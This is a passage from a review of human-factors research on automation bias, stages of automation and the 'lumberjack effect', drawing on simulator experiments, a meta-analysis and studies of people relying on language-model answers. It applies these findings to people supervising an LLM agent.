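In the icing and battlefield experiments, the error with a status display was in the description and the pilot made the choice, while the error with a command display was in the recommendation and the machine made the choice. The extra harm could have come from either difference. Accounts of the icing experiment also disagree about what the command display showed. Bragg and colleagues describe it as giving the response, while Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe it as showing the icing condition too. A pilot who saw both could have noticed if they didn't match.

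Manzey and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving everyone the same wrong diagnosis. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm came on, and the students had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected system by hand during the one-minute repair. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

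One group of 14 did all this unaided. The other three groups of 14 each had a different aid:

- The diagnosis aid named the fault and left the rest to the student.
- The recommendation aid named the fault and listed the actions to take.
- The implementation aid named the fault, listed the actions and carried them out once the student confirmed.

All the students had trained and passed a test on the system. Those with an aid knew that it could be wrong and had instructions to check its diagnoses. They could click on tanks, flow meters and graphs to see each reading for ten seconds. Most faults took two to four readings to confirm, and the hardest also required the student to adjust the system and watch what happened.

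After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Forty-three per cent of the students with the diagnosis aid followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 50 per cent of those with the recommendation aid and 36 per cent of those with the implementation aid, but the differences were not statistically significant. Thirteen of the 14 unaided students identified the same fault correctly, so the readings contained enough information to diagnose it.

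Students with the diagnosis aid had to plan every action themselves, but this gave them no detectable protection. The result therefore doesn't support the argument that people who still have to choose are more likely to notice bad information. However, the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a large benefit from keeping the choice. The three percentages represent six, seven and five students, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap between the diagnosis and recommendation aids runs from about 30 points in one direction to 44 in the other.

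The experiment also never paired a correct diagnosis with a wrong recommendation. In the licence task, an agent would do this if it reported the 3 per cent rise but advised cancelling anyway. Without that condition, we can't tell whether the students would have caught a wrong recommendation more often than a wrong diagnosis.

The implementation aid did have other drawbacks. Students who used it issued a correct repair order after about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other two aids, although all three aids gave the same diagnoses. For the hardest faults, they tended to read the gauges but skip the adjustments needed to be certain. After the aids were removed, they were slightly worse at keeping oxygen within its limits than at the start, while the other aided groups had improved. Their ability to diagnose faults didn't suffer. Measuring only how often students accepted the wrong diagnosis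 would therefore have missed the harm from automating the later stages, which showed up in return-to-manual performance.

An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), which Manzey and colleagues describe, used nearly the same task and found the reverse. People with the most automated aid spent more time checking its diagnoses, and did better by hand after the aid broke down. The aid acted on its own after a fixed interval unless the person vetoed the action, so people gained nothing by approving quickly. Manzey and colleagues warn that this difference in time pressure, along with strong practice effects, makes the result hard to interpret. But it suggests that the design of an approval step affects how carefully people check, regardless of the stage at which it comes.

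Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) tested two aids with different degrees of automation on people who had gone without sleep. The sleep-deprived people were more careful with the aids than rested people were.

The robotic-arm research more strongly supports the case against automating later stages. Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) had 36 people control a simulated arm with different amounts of help. Automating later stages improved routine performance and reduced workload, but severely hurt performance when the automation failed. An autopilot could keep moving the arm towards a wrong destination while the operator watched, as in the version Wickens describes in the NASA talk. In the life-support task, by contrast, no repair started until the student approved a diagnosis. Noticing a problem late does much more harm when the machine is already acting, which may explain why the stage of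 automation mattered so much more for the arm.

### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in Manzey and colleagues' experiment, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so a failure to check explains only some of the cases. The students who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right, as if they had noticed something odd and stopped to think. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

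In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested only the implementation aid, with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had opened them, but four of those couldn't recall them correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was much too low. Only one student followed the aid despite knowing that the evidence contradicted it. Among the 77 who had rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

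The numbers are small, and the students answered from memory, so a few may have seen the right value and misremembered it. Even so, the result suggests that a click doesn't prove oversight. A log can show that a manager opened the contract before approving a cancellation, but not that they noticed the date on its first page.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey had already argued in a 2010 review that complacency and automation bias are largely the same problem of attention. Complacency, the older term, means monitoring a machine too little, and researchers had usually studied it with automated control systems. Automation bias came from research on decision aids. They thought that in both cases people shift attention away from the automated task, particularly when other tasks compete for it. The shift depends on the person, the situation and the machine. It often helps, because the automation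 is usually right and people have other work to do.

This explains why both kinds of failure occur even when the evidence is in plain view. It also predicts a self-reinforcing loop, in which each correct output makes checking seem less worthwhile and each skipped check has no bad consequences. In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested how strong this loop is and how far a visible failure can interrupt it.

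Half of the students saw the aid fail at the start of the session, and half did not. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 9 of the 44 students who had not seen the early failure accepted it, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. In the longer sessions, students who saw the early failure regained their trust in the aid after about 20 correct diagnoses. Even then, these students checked 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent for students who had not seen the aid fail.

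There was less evidence for the loop itself. Whether students had received 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final failure made no significant difference. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones and 3 of 22 after 20. Wickens's claim that failures do most harm after a long period without errors would predict the opposite, though 20 diagnoses in an afternoon is not a long period.

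This experiment gives some reason to think that letting new supervisors see an agent fail before they start relying on it would help. But the students' extra checking worked because the readings exposed the error, and rereading a superseded contract would not expose the error in using it.

### What people could still check

All these experiments left people with a way to catch the error.

| Experiment | Support from the least automated aid | Stage automated | What people could still check |
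|---|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury | The aircraft's identity | Information analysis | The aircraft on the display |
| Sarter and Schroeder | The location of the ice | Information analysis | The shaking of the airframe and controls |
| Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman | Distances between units | Mostly information analysis | The map |
| Manzey and colleagues | The name of the fault | Information analysis | The system's readings |
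| Li, Wickens and colleagues | Guidance along a path | Action selection | Camera views of the arm |

Four of the five experiments compare information analysis with later stages, and the robotic-arm experiment covers only stages after information analysis. The battlefield aid measured distances on a map, which arguably is partly information acquisition, but it didn't decide which part of the map people saw. An LLM agent makes that kind of decision when it opens one contract and leaves another closed.

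An unaided group can show whether an experiment involves the kind of acquisition error that matters for agents. If people who work from the source data alone get the right answer, the data were adequate and the error was in the aid's interpretation. Manzey and colleagues' unaided students easily got the right answer. By contrast, a manager with no agent who received only the 2023 contract would also cancel the licence, because the error is in the material itself. An experiment on acquisition errors would need a faulty record that also misleads the unaided group, and a better source that people could find if they thought to look for it. The experiments in the table have nothing like this, so their finding that information support is safer applies only when people can check the information against something.

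Pilots in real cockpits have less information about icing than the simulator provided. In a survey by Bragg and colleagues, 93 per cent of the 386 airline pilots who replied said they detect ice mainly by looking for it, but they can't see the tailplane, and at night they may see very little of the aircraft. Bragg and colleagues also report that autopilots contributed to many icing accidents by masking the effect of ice on the controls. An autopilot adjusts the controls to keep the aircraft steady, so the pilot doesn't feel the change. Automating action implementation can therefore remove some of a person's own evidence about the situation, which makes the contrast between early and late stages less clear. Similarly, if an agent files a vendor's letters automatically, a manager who used to open them might not see the new contract they would otherwise have remembered.

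The project's engineers were also concerned about information acquisition within the aid itself. Their icing detector was a neural network, a program trained on simulated flights to estimate how badly ice had affected the aircraft. It was almost perfect when its inputs included the forces on the hinges of the control surfaces, and clearly less accurate without them. The engineers warned that real measurements might not be as good as the simulated ones. In the experiment with pilots, researchers put the errors into the display, not the sensors, and left the physical cues intact, so a pilot always had a second source of information that didn't depend on the aid. If the same fault had affected both the display and the pilot's other instruments, the pilot would have had much less evidence that something was wrong.

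### Targets without markers and alerts that stay silent

Some experiments involved automation that directed people's attention, which is closer to the acquisition stage. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, in their account of the four stages, distinguish highlighting, which marks some items and leaves the rest visible, from filtering, which shows only the selected items. Laboratory researchers have mostly studied highlighting.

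Yeh and Wickens (2001) had people search simulated terrain for military targets while a computer marked the location of some of them. The marks helped people find those targets but drew attention away from the rest of the scene, so people missed unmarked targets they knew were more important. Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) also found that people overlooked important unmarked targets when cueing was shown on helmet-mounted and hand-held displays.

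In these experiments, people could miss the most important thing in view even when every mark was accurate. A supervisor can likewise miss the clause that matters when an agent's summary correctly quotes three others but omits that one. In the experiments, the unmarked target was still on the screen. If an agent filters out a clause, the supervisor doesn't see it and has to suspect that something is missing before they can look for it. It seems reasonable to expect filtering to cause more misses than highlighting, but the cueing experiments didn't test that.

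People can also miss an event when an automated aid fails to announce it. In Skitka's first NASA experiment, students followed the aid's wrong instructions more often than they missed unannounced events. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The difference between the two error rates suggests that a wrong instruction misleads people more than a missing alert does, but the rates aren't strictly comparable because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it, even if the student pressed the wrong button. This makes missed events look rarer.

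The comparison with unaided students is easier to interpret. The unaided students caught nearly all of the same events, so the events weren't hard to see. The students with the aid didn't use the attention they saved to do better on the tracking task, which demanded the most continuous attention, and they rated the work as equally difficult.

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues later tested two remedies in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000). Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and crews of two made both kinds about as often as people working alone. A trained person can question a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts them to check for information that is missing, such as a 2025 contract that an agent never mentions.

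Professionals may also be vulnerable when automation fails to alert them to a problem. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) tested air traffic controllers with automation that helped them detect conflicts between aircraft. Reliable automation helped them find conflicts sooner and more often, and imperfect automation made their performance significantly worse. Automation that tended to miss conflicts appeared to do more harm than automation that tended to raise false alarms, but the difference was marginal. Other research on alarms has often found the opposite, because people who hear too many false alarms begin to ignore the true ones.

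Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared missing and wrong advice more directly in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. People diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. When it first failed, it gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group none. A control group never had an aid. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People whose aid gave no diagnosis took longer and made somewhat more errors, but many still worked out the answer.

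This result suggests that an acquisition error is fairly mild if it only leaves out information, but it applies to cases where people can see that a diagnosis is missing and that they have to do the work themselves. Skitka's students couldn't tell when the aid had failed to announce an event, because it was also silent when nothing was happening. A file that an agent never opened is usually like Skitka's case, because the agent still produces a complete summary and a confident recommendation. The missing information then leads to wrong advice, and evidence from Wickens, Clegg and colleagues indicates that wrong advice does more damage than none. The problem is milder if the agent reports "no current contract found", because the manager then knows to look for one.

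### From short messages to an agent's account

These experiments can establish cause and effect more firmly than incident reports can, because the researchers controlled when the aids failed and compared people with and without them. Manzey and colleagues could attribute their aided students' errors to the aid's wrong diagnosis because nearly all the unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly. After a real accident, an investigator can rarely tell what the same operator would have done without the aid.

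That control was possible because the tasks had known answers. A valve was either blocked or not, and ice was on the wing, the tail, both or neither. Skitka could score every response because the gauges were always right. But a manager who asks an agent to recommend a supplier may accept a reasonable choice that another manager would reject, and a researcher would struggle to say which manager had missed an error. The finding that recommendations are riskier than descriptions may not hold in the same way when several recommendations are defensible and the description depends on what the agent selects as relevant.

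The experiments were also short, and the aids failed either often or at a moment the researcher chose. The icing displays were wrong 30 per cent of the time, which would soon make an office worker stop using an agent. Manzey and colleagues timed the critical failure to come after a few hours of use. They point out that skill loss and automation bias normally develop over months or years, so the weak return-to-manual effects they found may understate the real ones. A longer trial could also reveal habits that protect people, such as always opening the contract before a large payment.

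The aids also gave little explanation. They showed a location, a fault or an instruction, and the person had to decide whether to believe it. An LLM agent can quote its source, give reasons and answer follow-up questions. A good explanation could lead the manager to the contract clause that exposes a mistake, but a fluent one could make opening the contract seem unnecessary. Experiments in which the diagnosis was a few words on a screen can't show which effect is stronger. An early aviation study gives reason for caution. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues tested a language-model alerting agent with 23 pilots in simulated flights and found that a naive version could increase fatal accidents because the model invented information.

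## Pooled results and the dispute over expert operators

Most experiments on decision aids, such as the life-support experiment with 14 students per aid, had too few participants to support firm conclusions on their own. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. That meta-analysis provides most of the statistical support for the lumberjack effect and is the source of the claim that automation becomes much riskier once a machine moves from analysing information to selecting actions.

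### Ranking conditions and counting pairs

Onnasch and colleagues used degree of automation as a common measure to pool experiments on aircraft, robotic arms and life-support systems. The degree rises when a system automates more of a stage or automates a later stage. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and gave unaided work a rank of zero.

Ranking systems by degree of automation doesn't show how far apart they are, and some pairs can't be ranked. Suppose one manager lets an agent read the contracts and then decides alone, while another reads the contracts, types the price increases into a program and lets the program decide. The first has automated more of an early stage and the second more of a late one, so neither ranks higher. None of the 18 experiments compared systems like these, although that comparison would show most directly whether handing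 over the reading harms supervision more than handing over the decision.

Onnasch and colleagues then ranked the same conditions by how well people did. Conditions that differed significantly got different ranks, and the rest tied. Kendall's tau measures how far the two rankings agree. The values they printed fit this version of the formula:

τ = (C − D) / √(P × (P − T))

P is the number of pairs of conditions. C is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition did better, D the number in which it did worse, and T the number of ties. A tau of +1 means performance always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

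In an example with three aids, all of them break down and people have to work by hand. The group that had used the most automated aid does significantly worse than the other two groups, which do equally well. Two of the three comparisons between groups count against automation and one is a tie, so tau is −2 / √(3 × 2), or −.816.

The last step was to average the taus for each outcome, counting every experiment equally whatever its size.

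| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | Better results while the automation works |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | Worse results by hand after a breakdown |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | Poorer grasp of the task |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | Less effort, though experiments disagreed widely |

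The benefit in routine work is well supported, but the two harms are less certain. Onnasch and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction, and got p-values of .03 for return-to-manual performance and just under .05 for situation awareness. Two-tailed tests would give about .06 and .10. The results for situation awareness were also inconsistent. It fell with more automation in five experiments, rose in two and showed no relationship in four.

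The method probably hides some real effects, because a small experiment that narrowly misses significance counts as a tie. It also ignores effect size, so a two-second delay and a failure to recover at all would get the same ranks if both were statistically significant. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledged that this coding was coarse, but few of the original papers reported effect sizes they could have used instead.

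### Two experiments behind the largest figure

Onnasch and colleagues next examined why the trade-off was stronger in some experiments than in others. Participants' expertise, their training, the number of tasks and the quality of the displays made no clear difference, but the stage of automation did. In the six experiments that compared support for information analysis with support for action selection, the average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance. They attributed the drop in return-to-manual performance to the generation effect, since people who still choose their own actions should keep a better grasp of the situation.

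Their table of results by experiment suggests that the −.90 is based on only two of the six experiments. Those two have values for return-to-manual performance: −.816 in the life-support experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, and −1 in the sleep-loss experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey. Their mean is −.91, close to the published figure. The other four, including Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, appear to have values for routine performance but none for manual work after a breakdown. This reading of the table also reproduces the published average of −.34 across all nine experiments with return-to-manual values, and leaves an average of about −.17 for the seven that did not cross the boundary. The match is weaker for routine performance, where the six experiments average +.74 on this reading but the figure in the text is +.68.

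If this reading is right, the most striking number in the meta-analysis comes from two experiments by the same three researchers, two of whom also worked on the meta-analysis. Their data may be sound, but other laboratories would need to replicate the result before anyone could treat it as a general law. When an experiment has only two aids to rank, a single significant difference of any size produces a tau of +1 or −1, so a tau near −1 does not imply a large loss.

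In the life-support experiment, only students with the implementation aid, which also carried out the repair, got worse at controlling the oxygen by hand. The loss was small, and it appeared one step after the machine began recommending actions, so it doesn't clearly fall at the boundary. This is a reason for caution about automation that does everything, but it is weaker evidence about automating the choice alone.

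Situation awareness doesn't drop sharply at the boundary either. Three of the six experiments that crossed it measured situation awareness, with taus of −.707, 0 and 0. Their average of −.24 is slightly weaker than the −.32 for the eight experiments that didn't cross the boundary. If making choices protected people mainly by keeping them aware of the situation, awareness should have fallen more where the machine took over the choices. Three experiments are too few to reject that explanation, but they don't support it.

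### Breakdowns are not silent errors

For return-to-manual performance, Onnasch and colleagues counted only complete breakdowns, after which people had to resume the task by hand. In the licence task, the equivalent is an agent that is out of service when notice is due. With a silent error, the manager first has to suspect that something is wrong. A manager who could handle the renewal by hand may still approve a mistaken cancellation, and one who has forgotten the procedure might still question a 20 per cent increase. An agent that is out of service makes neither acquisition errors nor action-selection errors, so a return-to-manual score can't show which of these errors people are more likely to miss.

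The meta-analysis included evidence on silent errors under situation awareness. Besides direct tests of what people knew, Onnasch and colleagues counted omission and commission errors as signs that people had lost track of the task. The situation awareness average of −.29 is therefore more relevant to supervising an agent than the −.90 is, although it combines missed errors with other measures.

Even that average doesn't isolate the effect of stage. Four conditions produce the life-support experiment's −.707 when the unaided group does better than three aided groups that don't differ from one another. Wrong diagnoses followed the same pattern and were rare without an aid but similarly common with each of the three. An average can therefore suggest that awareness falls steadily with more automation when the main difference is between having an aid and having none.

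Another difficulty is that systems that automate a later stage usually automate the earlier ones too. All three aids in the life-support experiment named the fault, so comparing them shows the effect of adding a stage, but not what would happen if people diagnosed the fault themselves and the machine chose the repair. The meta-analysis therefore offers some guidance on how much of a job to delegate, but little on which of an agent's errors its supervisor will miss.

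One of the pooled experiments did include a condition that automated only information acquisition. In *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, Sethumadhavan measured how quickly people noticed impending collisions between aircraft. When the automation was unreliable, people with more advanced automation took significantly longer than people with the acquisition aid. Poorer awareness of the aircraft's altitudes and destinations accounted for the difference. This supports the lumberjack effect more directly than a return-to-manual score, because people had to notice the danger. But Sethumadhavan assessed awareness by how far people monitored the aircraft's details, so those details must have been available to them, whereas a manager doesn't see the details of a contract that the agent never opened.

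### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Participants in all but four of the pooled experiments were students. Expert operators might cope better than students because they know the system and rarely work on only one problem, or worse because they have learned to trust equipment that has been reliable for years.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with eight licensed crews in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant. A computerised system helped the crews follow operating procedures. Each crew used it at three degrees of automation and also did the work manually.

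The crews first spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system. One of 16 pilot valves failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue because the plant no longer met the conditions for the next step. Further disturbances then brought the relief system into use again, and the crews had to close a separate block valve quickly to limit the loss of coolant.

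Under the lumberjack effect, crews with more automation should have less work, be less aware of the situation and handle the fault worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the fault, and situation awareness rose with automation. They concluded that designers of complex systems should be cautious about predictions based on simple laboratory tasks.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the valve failed and the procedure system did not. They also objected to the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important different plant readings had been, and researchers compared these ratings with plant experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The defence was that the stuck valve caused trouble throughout the scenario, so operators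 had to keep track of it to judge what mattered. The meta-analysis was not much stricter, since it accepted some kinds of mistake as evidence of lost awareness. Still, knowing a valve's position is closer to what a supervisor needs than knowing that the valve matters. For example, a manager may correctly rate the contract as the most important file and still approve a cancellation based on the wrong version.

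The operators' opinions fitted the lumberjack effect better than their performance did. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, date the experiment to 2002 and report that the crews' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems varied significantly with the degree of automation (effect size .20). Crews reported more difficulty when the system did more. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight because they addressed the research question directly. But the system was new to the operators, so the ratings may partly reflect unfamiliarity or dislike. The ratings measure how the work felt, and the crews' handling of the valve showed no matching decline.

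Wickens and colleagues made two further criticisms. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference, and the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to the first criticism by adding data from two more scenarios. The enlarged analysis had a statistical power of .94, meaning a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. They still found no effect of automation on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). A substantial effect is therefore unlikely in this kind of fault, though the analysis could have missed a small one. The second criticism stands, but the lack of a routine performance measure doesn't explain why the predicted decline in how crews handled failures did not appear.

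For someone overseeing an LLM agent, the first objection matters most. A procedure system that stops at a step it can't complete is like an agent that asks for help when it can't open a folder. The stop alerts the crew to a problem, as a breakdown does. The experiment therefore counts against the claim that more automation always makes experts worse at handling trouble, but it doesn't show whether the same crews would have noticed if the system had misread the valve without signaling any uncertainty.

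### How general the effect is

Other results besides the nuclear one cast doubt on the lumberjack effect in realistic work. The slides by Jamieson and Skraaning list six experiments in complex settings, including air traffic control, drone operation and two nuclear simulators. Five of them measured situation awareness, and none found that it fell significantly with automation. In the earlier nuclear experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on performance after a failure. Its participants were mostly engineers, not licensed operators, and worked alone instead of in crews.

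Several of these experiments were very small. One drone experiment had six participants, and another had three per condition. A non-significant result from so few people doesn't show that there is no effect. The meta-analysis has the same weakness, since it also counts a non-significant result as a tau of zero. Jamieson and Skraaning's larger reanalysis is better evidence against the effect than this list of experiments.

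Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based nuclear emergency procedures, and found that more automation improved operators' performance and reduced their workload but lowered their situation awareness. The lumberjack effect predicts this pattern for normal operation. The effect can evidently occur in nuclear work, even though Jamieson and Skraaning found awareness rising there. The type of procedure and the way researchers measure awareness may matter as much as the setting.

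Jamieson and Skraaning also have a more basic objection to degree of automation as a measure. In a 1998 nuclear experiment, process experts had classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to verify this from records of the plant's controllers, interlocks and automatic programs. They counted how many devices were active, how long they ran and how often operators took over from them manually. Different calculations ranked the scenarios differently, so they could have justified almost any classification by choosing which calculation to use.

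LLM agents present the same difficulty. One software renewal may involve thirty file searches and a simple decision, while another involves one file and a long exchange about whether the software is still worth buying. Tool calls, time spent and human approvals could rank these runs differently. The measure works best for comparing two versions of a product that differ at one stage, and is much less useful for ranking whole jobs.

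In another simulator experiment, in 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. Researchers searched the results for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop, or lost touch with what the automation was doing. They found 17 probable cases, but closer review by plant experts did not confirm the expected loss of performance. The result shows that highly automated work doesn't inevitably leave skilled people unable to respond, but it can't show that automation was harmless, because there was no comparison group with less automation.

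### What counts as an automation failure

The argument over the stuck valve led to a wider one about what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that both narrow and broad definitions weaken predictions about human performance. They say researchers who count only isolated faults inside the machine miss many of the events that cause accidents, while counting every unexpected event makes it unclear which failures a theory applies to.

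*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* proposes three groups of automation failure. An elementary failure is the loss of a single automated function, as when a device loses power. A systemic failure arises from connections between parts, as when a faulty sensor feeds bad data to automation that otherwise works normally. An interaction breakdown happens when people can't tell what the machine is doing, for instance because it has changed mode without a clear indication. The paper uses three aviation events to illustrate the need for a wider definition of automation failure.

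An agent's acquisition errors fit best in the systemic group. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, an automated function responded as programmed to a faulty sensor reading and pushed the aircraft's nose down. In the licence task, the agent likewise applies the manager's rule correctly, but to the superseded contract.

Experiments rarely include systemic failures. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and sorted 93 of them by the kinds of failure they used. Only two had systemic failures. Most involved unexpected changes in how the automation behaved, and many of these used similar scenarios in which the driver had to take over. The large literature on drivers taking over therefore provides little evidence about people who supervise a machine with bad data.

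The commentaries on this proposal disagreed mainly about where to draw the boundary of the system. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues that the main job of human-factors specialists is to make sure people can see what the automation is doing, including when it performs as designed and a safety event still follows. In the licence task, this would mean asking why the approval screen didn't show the 2025 contract. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, places failures within a system of many people and machines. On that view, the explanation should also include the colleague who left both contracts in the same folder.

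Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, points out that the idea of automation failure becomes less useful as the system's boundaries expand, and sees benefits in allowing several definitions of it. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offer a second classification to complement the first, based on a long-standing distinction between skilled routines, rule-following and reasoning from knowledge.

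A wide definition of failure helps a company find everything that might go wrong, but researchers comparing the stages need a narrower one that separates the fault from its cause and its consequences. Otherwise, the failure may be the outdated file in one experiment, the agent's choice to read it in another and the manager's approval in a third, and the results will not be comparable. Wickens and colleagues proposed a workable compromise, which is to define a failure as the support system itself giving wrong output or leaving out something critical. An agent that reports the wrong price increase has failed by that definition even if every component worked as its developers intended.

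### Newer experiments with missed conflicts

Meta-analyses since 2014 have mostly addressed related questions. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* pooled studies from 2000 to 2025 on adaptive automation, which shifts work between people and machines as conditions change. Adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (2025) examined workload, where drivers look and what else they do while the car partly drives itself. Neither compared errors at different stages.

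Experiments in simulated air traffic control address that question more directly. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave each of 204 students one of two aids. The less automated aid highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would come too close and acted if necessary. The more automated aid resolved conflicts by itself, sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both aids missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts, which the student then had to resolve.

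The title refers to return-to-manual performance, but these errors were silent. The aid kept working, and no alarm sounded until the aircraft were already too close. Students with the more automated aid took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but they resolved about as many and raised fewer false alarms over aircraft that would have passed safely. Griffiths and colleagues didn't measure situation awareness, so the experiment can't show why the students were slower.

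The highlighting aid automated the early stages, so its misses resemble acquisition errors more than most laboratory failures do. But it failed on one conflict in five, which gave students many chances to learn that an unmarked pair might still collide.

Another air traffic experiment at the University of Western Australia, with 192 participants, made the automation fail only once. Some participants had only the highlighting, and others had only the automation that resolved conflicts. The share who missed the conflict was 42 percentage points higher when the highlighting failed than when the resolving automation failed, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The unmarked aircraft were still on the screen, but participants seem to have relied on the highlighting to tell them where to look.

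The two experiments may not contradict each other. Repeated misses may have taught the students in the first experiment to search the whole screen, while people in the second had no reason to do so until it was too late. Neither experiment varied the number of failures to test this. If the explanation is right, the advantage of keeping people involved in the choice depends on whether they still look for information that the machine hasn't pointed out.

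Other groups in the second experiment had both kinds of automation, so they could check one against the other. When the highlighting worked and only the resolving automation failed, people caught the error 23.6 seconds sooner than those without highlighting, and slightly fewer missed it. This fits the argument about the chain from world to action, which predicts that a correct record helps people catch a wrong action. When both kinds of automation failed on the same conflict, the share of people who missed the error was 15 percentage points higher than among those without highlighting.

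## Experiments with people relying on language-model answers

Since 2021, researchers have run experiments in which people receive an answer, summary or recommendation from a language model that is sometimes wrong. Judging one output is easier than supervising an agent through a long run, but in several of these experiments the model supplies the facts as well as interpreting them, which the older decision aids hardly ever did. A person who asks a chatbot how much a car can carry may see only the answer, whereas people in the air traffic experiments could still see an aircraft on the screen when the automation failed to mark it.

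### Answers without sources

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 online workers to choose vehicles for a delivery business. In each of five tasks, participants chose between two SUVs, and the better one had more cargo space for its length with the rear seats folded down. Thirty-nine participants used an ordinary search engine. The other 51 used a tool, built on the early ChatGPT model GPT-3.5, that answered in prose without links.

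On the four easy tasks, people using the model chose correctly 95 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people using the search engine, and took roughly half as long. The fifth task included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the seats up. Accuracy on that task was 47 per cent with the model and 93 per cent with the search engine.

The model's answer to the fifth task depended on how people worded the question. It was correct for 24 of the 51 people, who all chose the right car, and wrong for the other 27, who all chose the wrong one. None of those 27 looked up either car's measurements again, although the cargo space the model gave for the 4Runner was oddly small for such a large car. Afterwards, the people who used the model rated their results just as reliable as the people who used the search engine did.

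A wrong measurement is an error in information acquisition, but most of the people it misled had pasted the whole question into the tool, so the tool probably also recommended the wrong car. Like Skitka's cockpit task, the experiment can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of the recommendation. It also dates from spring 2023, and the model answered from memory, whereas a current chatbot can look the figure up. The findings on how people reacted are likely to stay relevant longer than the model's error rate.

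A second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, tested a warning. Some people saw a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50 per cent or less. On the hard task, accuracy was 26 per cent without colours, 53 per cent with red warnings, and 58 per cent when high-probability numbers also appeared in green. The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that of 19 people who saw no colours and began with a complete question, only two asked a useful follow-up when the answer was wrong, the same number as when it was right.

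Asking again helped because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard task. A model without that help might repeat its mistake. The red warning also depends on the model having low confidence in the number. If an agent copied "20 per cent" from a superseded contract, the figure would probably not turn red, because it appears in the text the agent is reading.

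### A source that people could have opened

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) used a much newer model and left the sources on the screen. The experiment asked 917 people in the United States and Britain questions about news videos of up to five minutes. One group had only the videos. A second group could also question Gemini 3 Flash, which had processed the same videos. A third group had an assistant that was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible but false answers in the third round. The assistant only reported what the videos contained and made no recommendations, so this experiment comes closer to isolating an acquisition error than the SUV experiment does.

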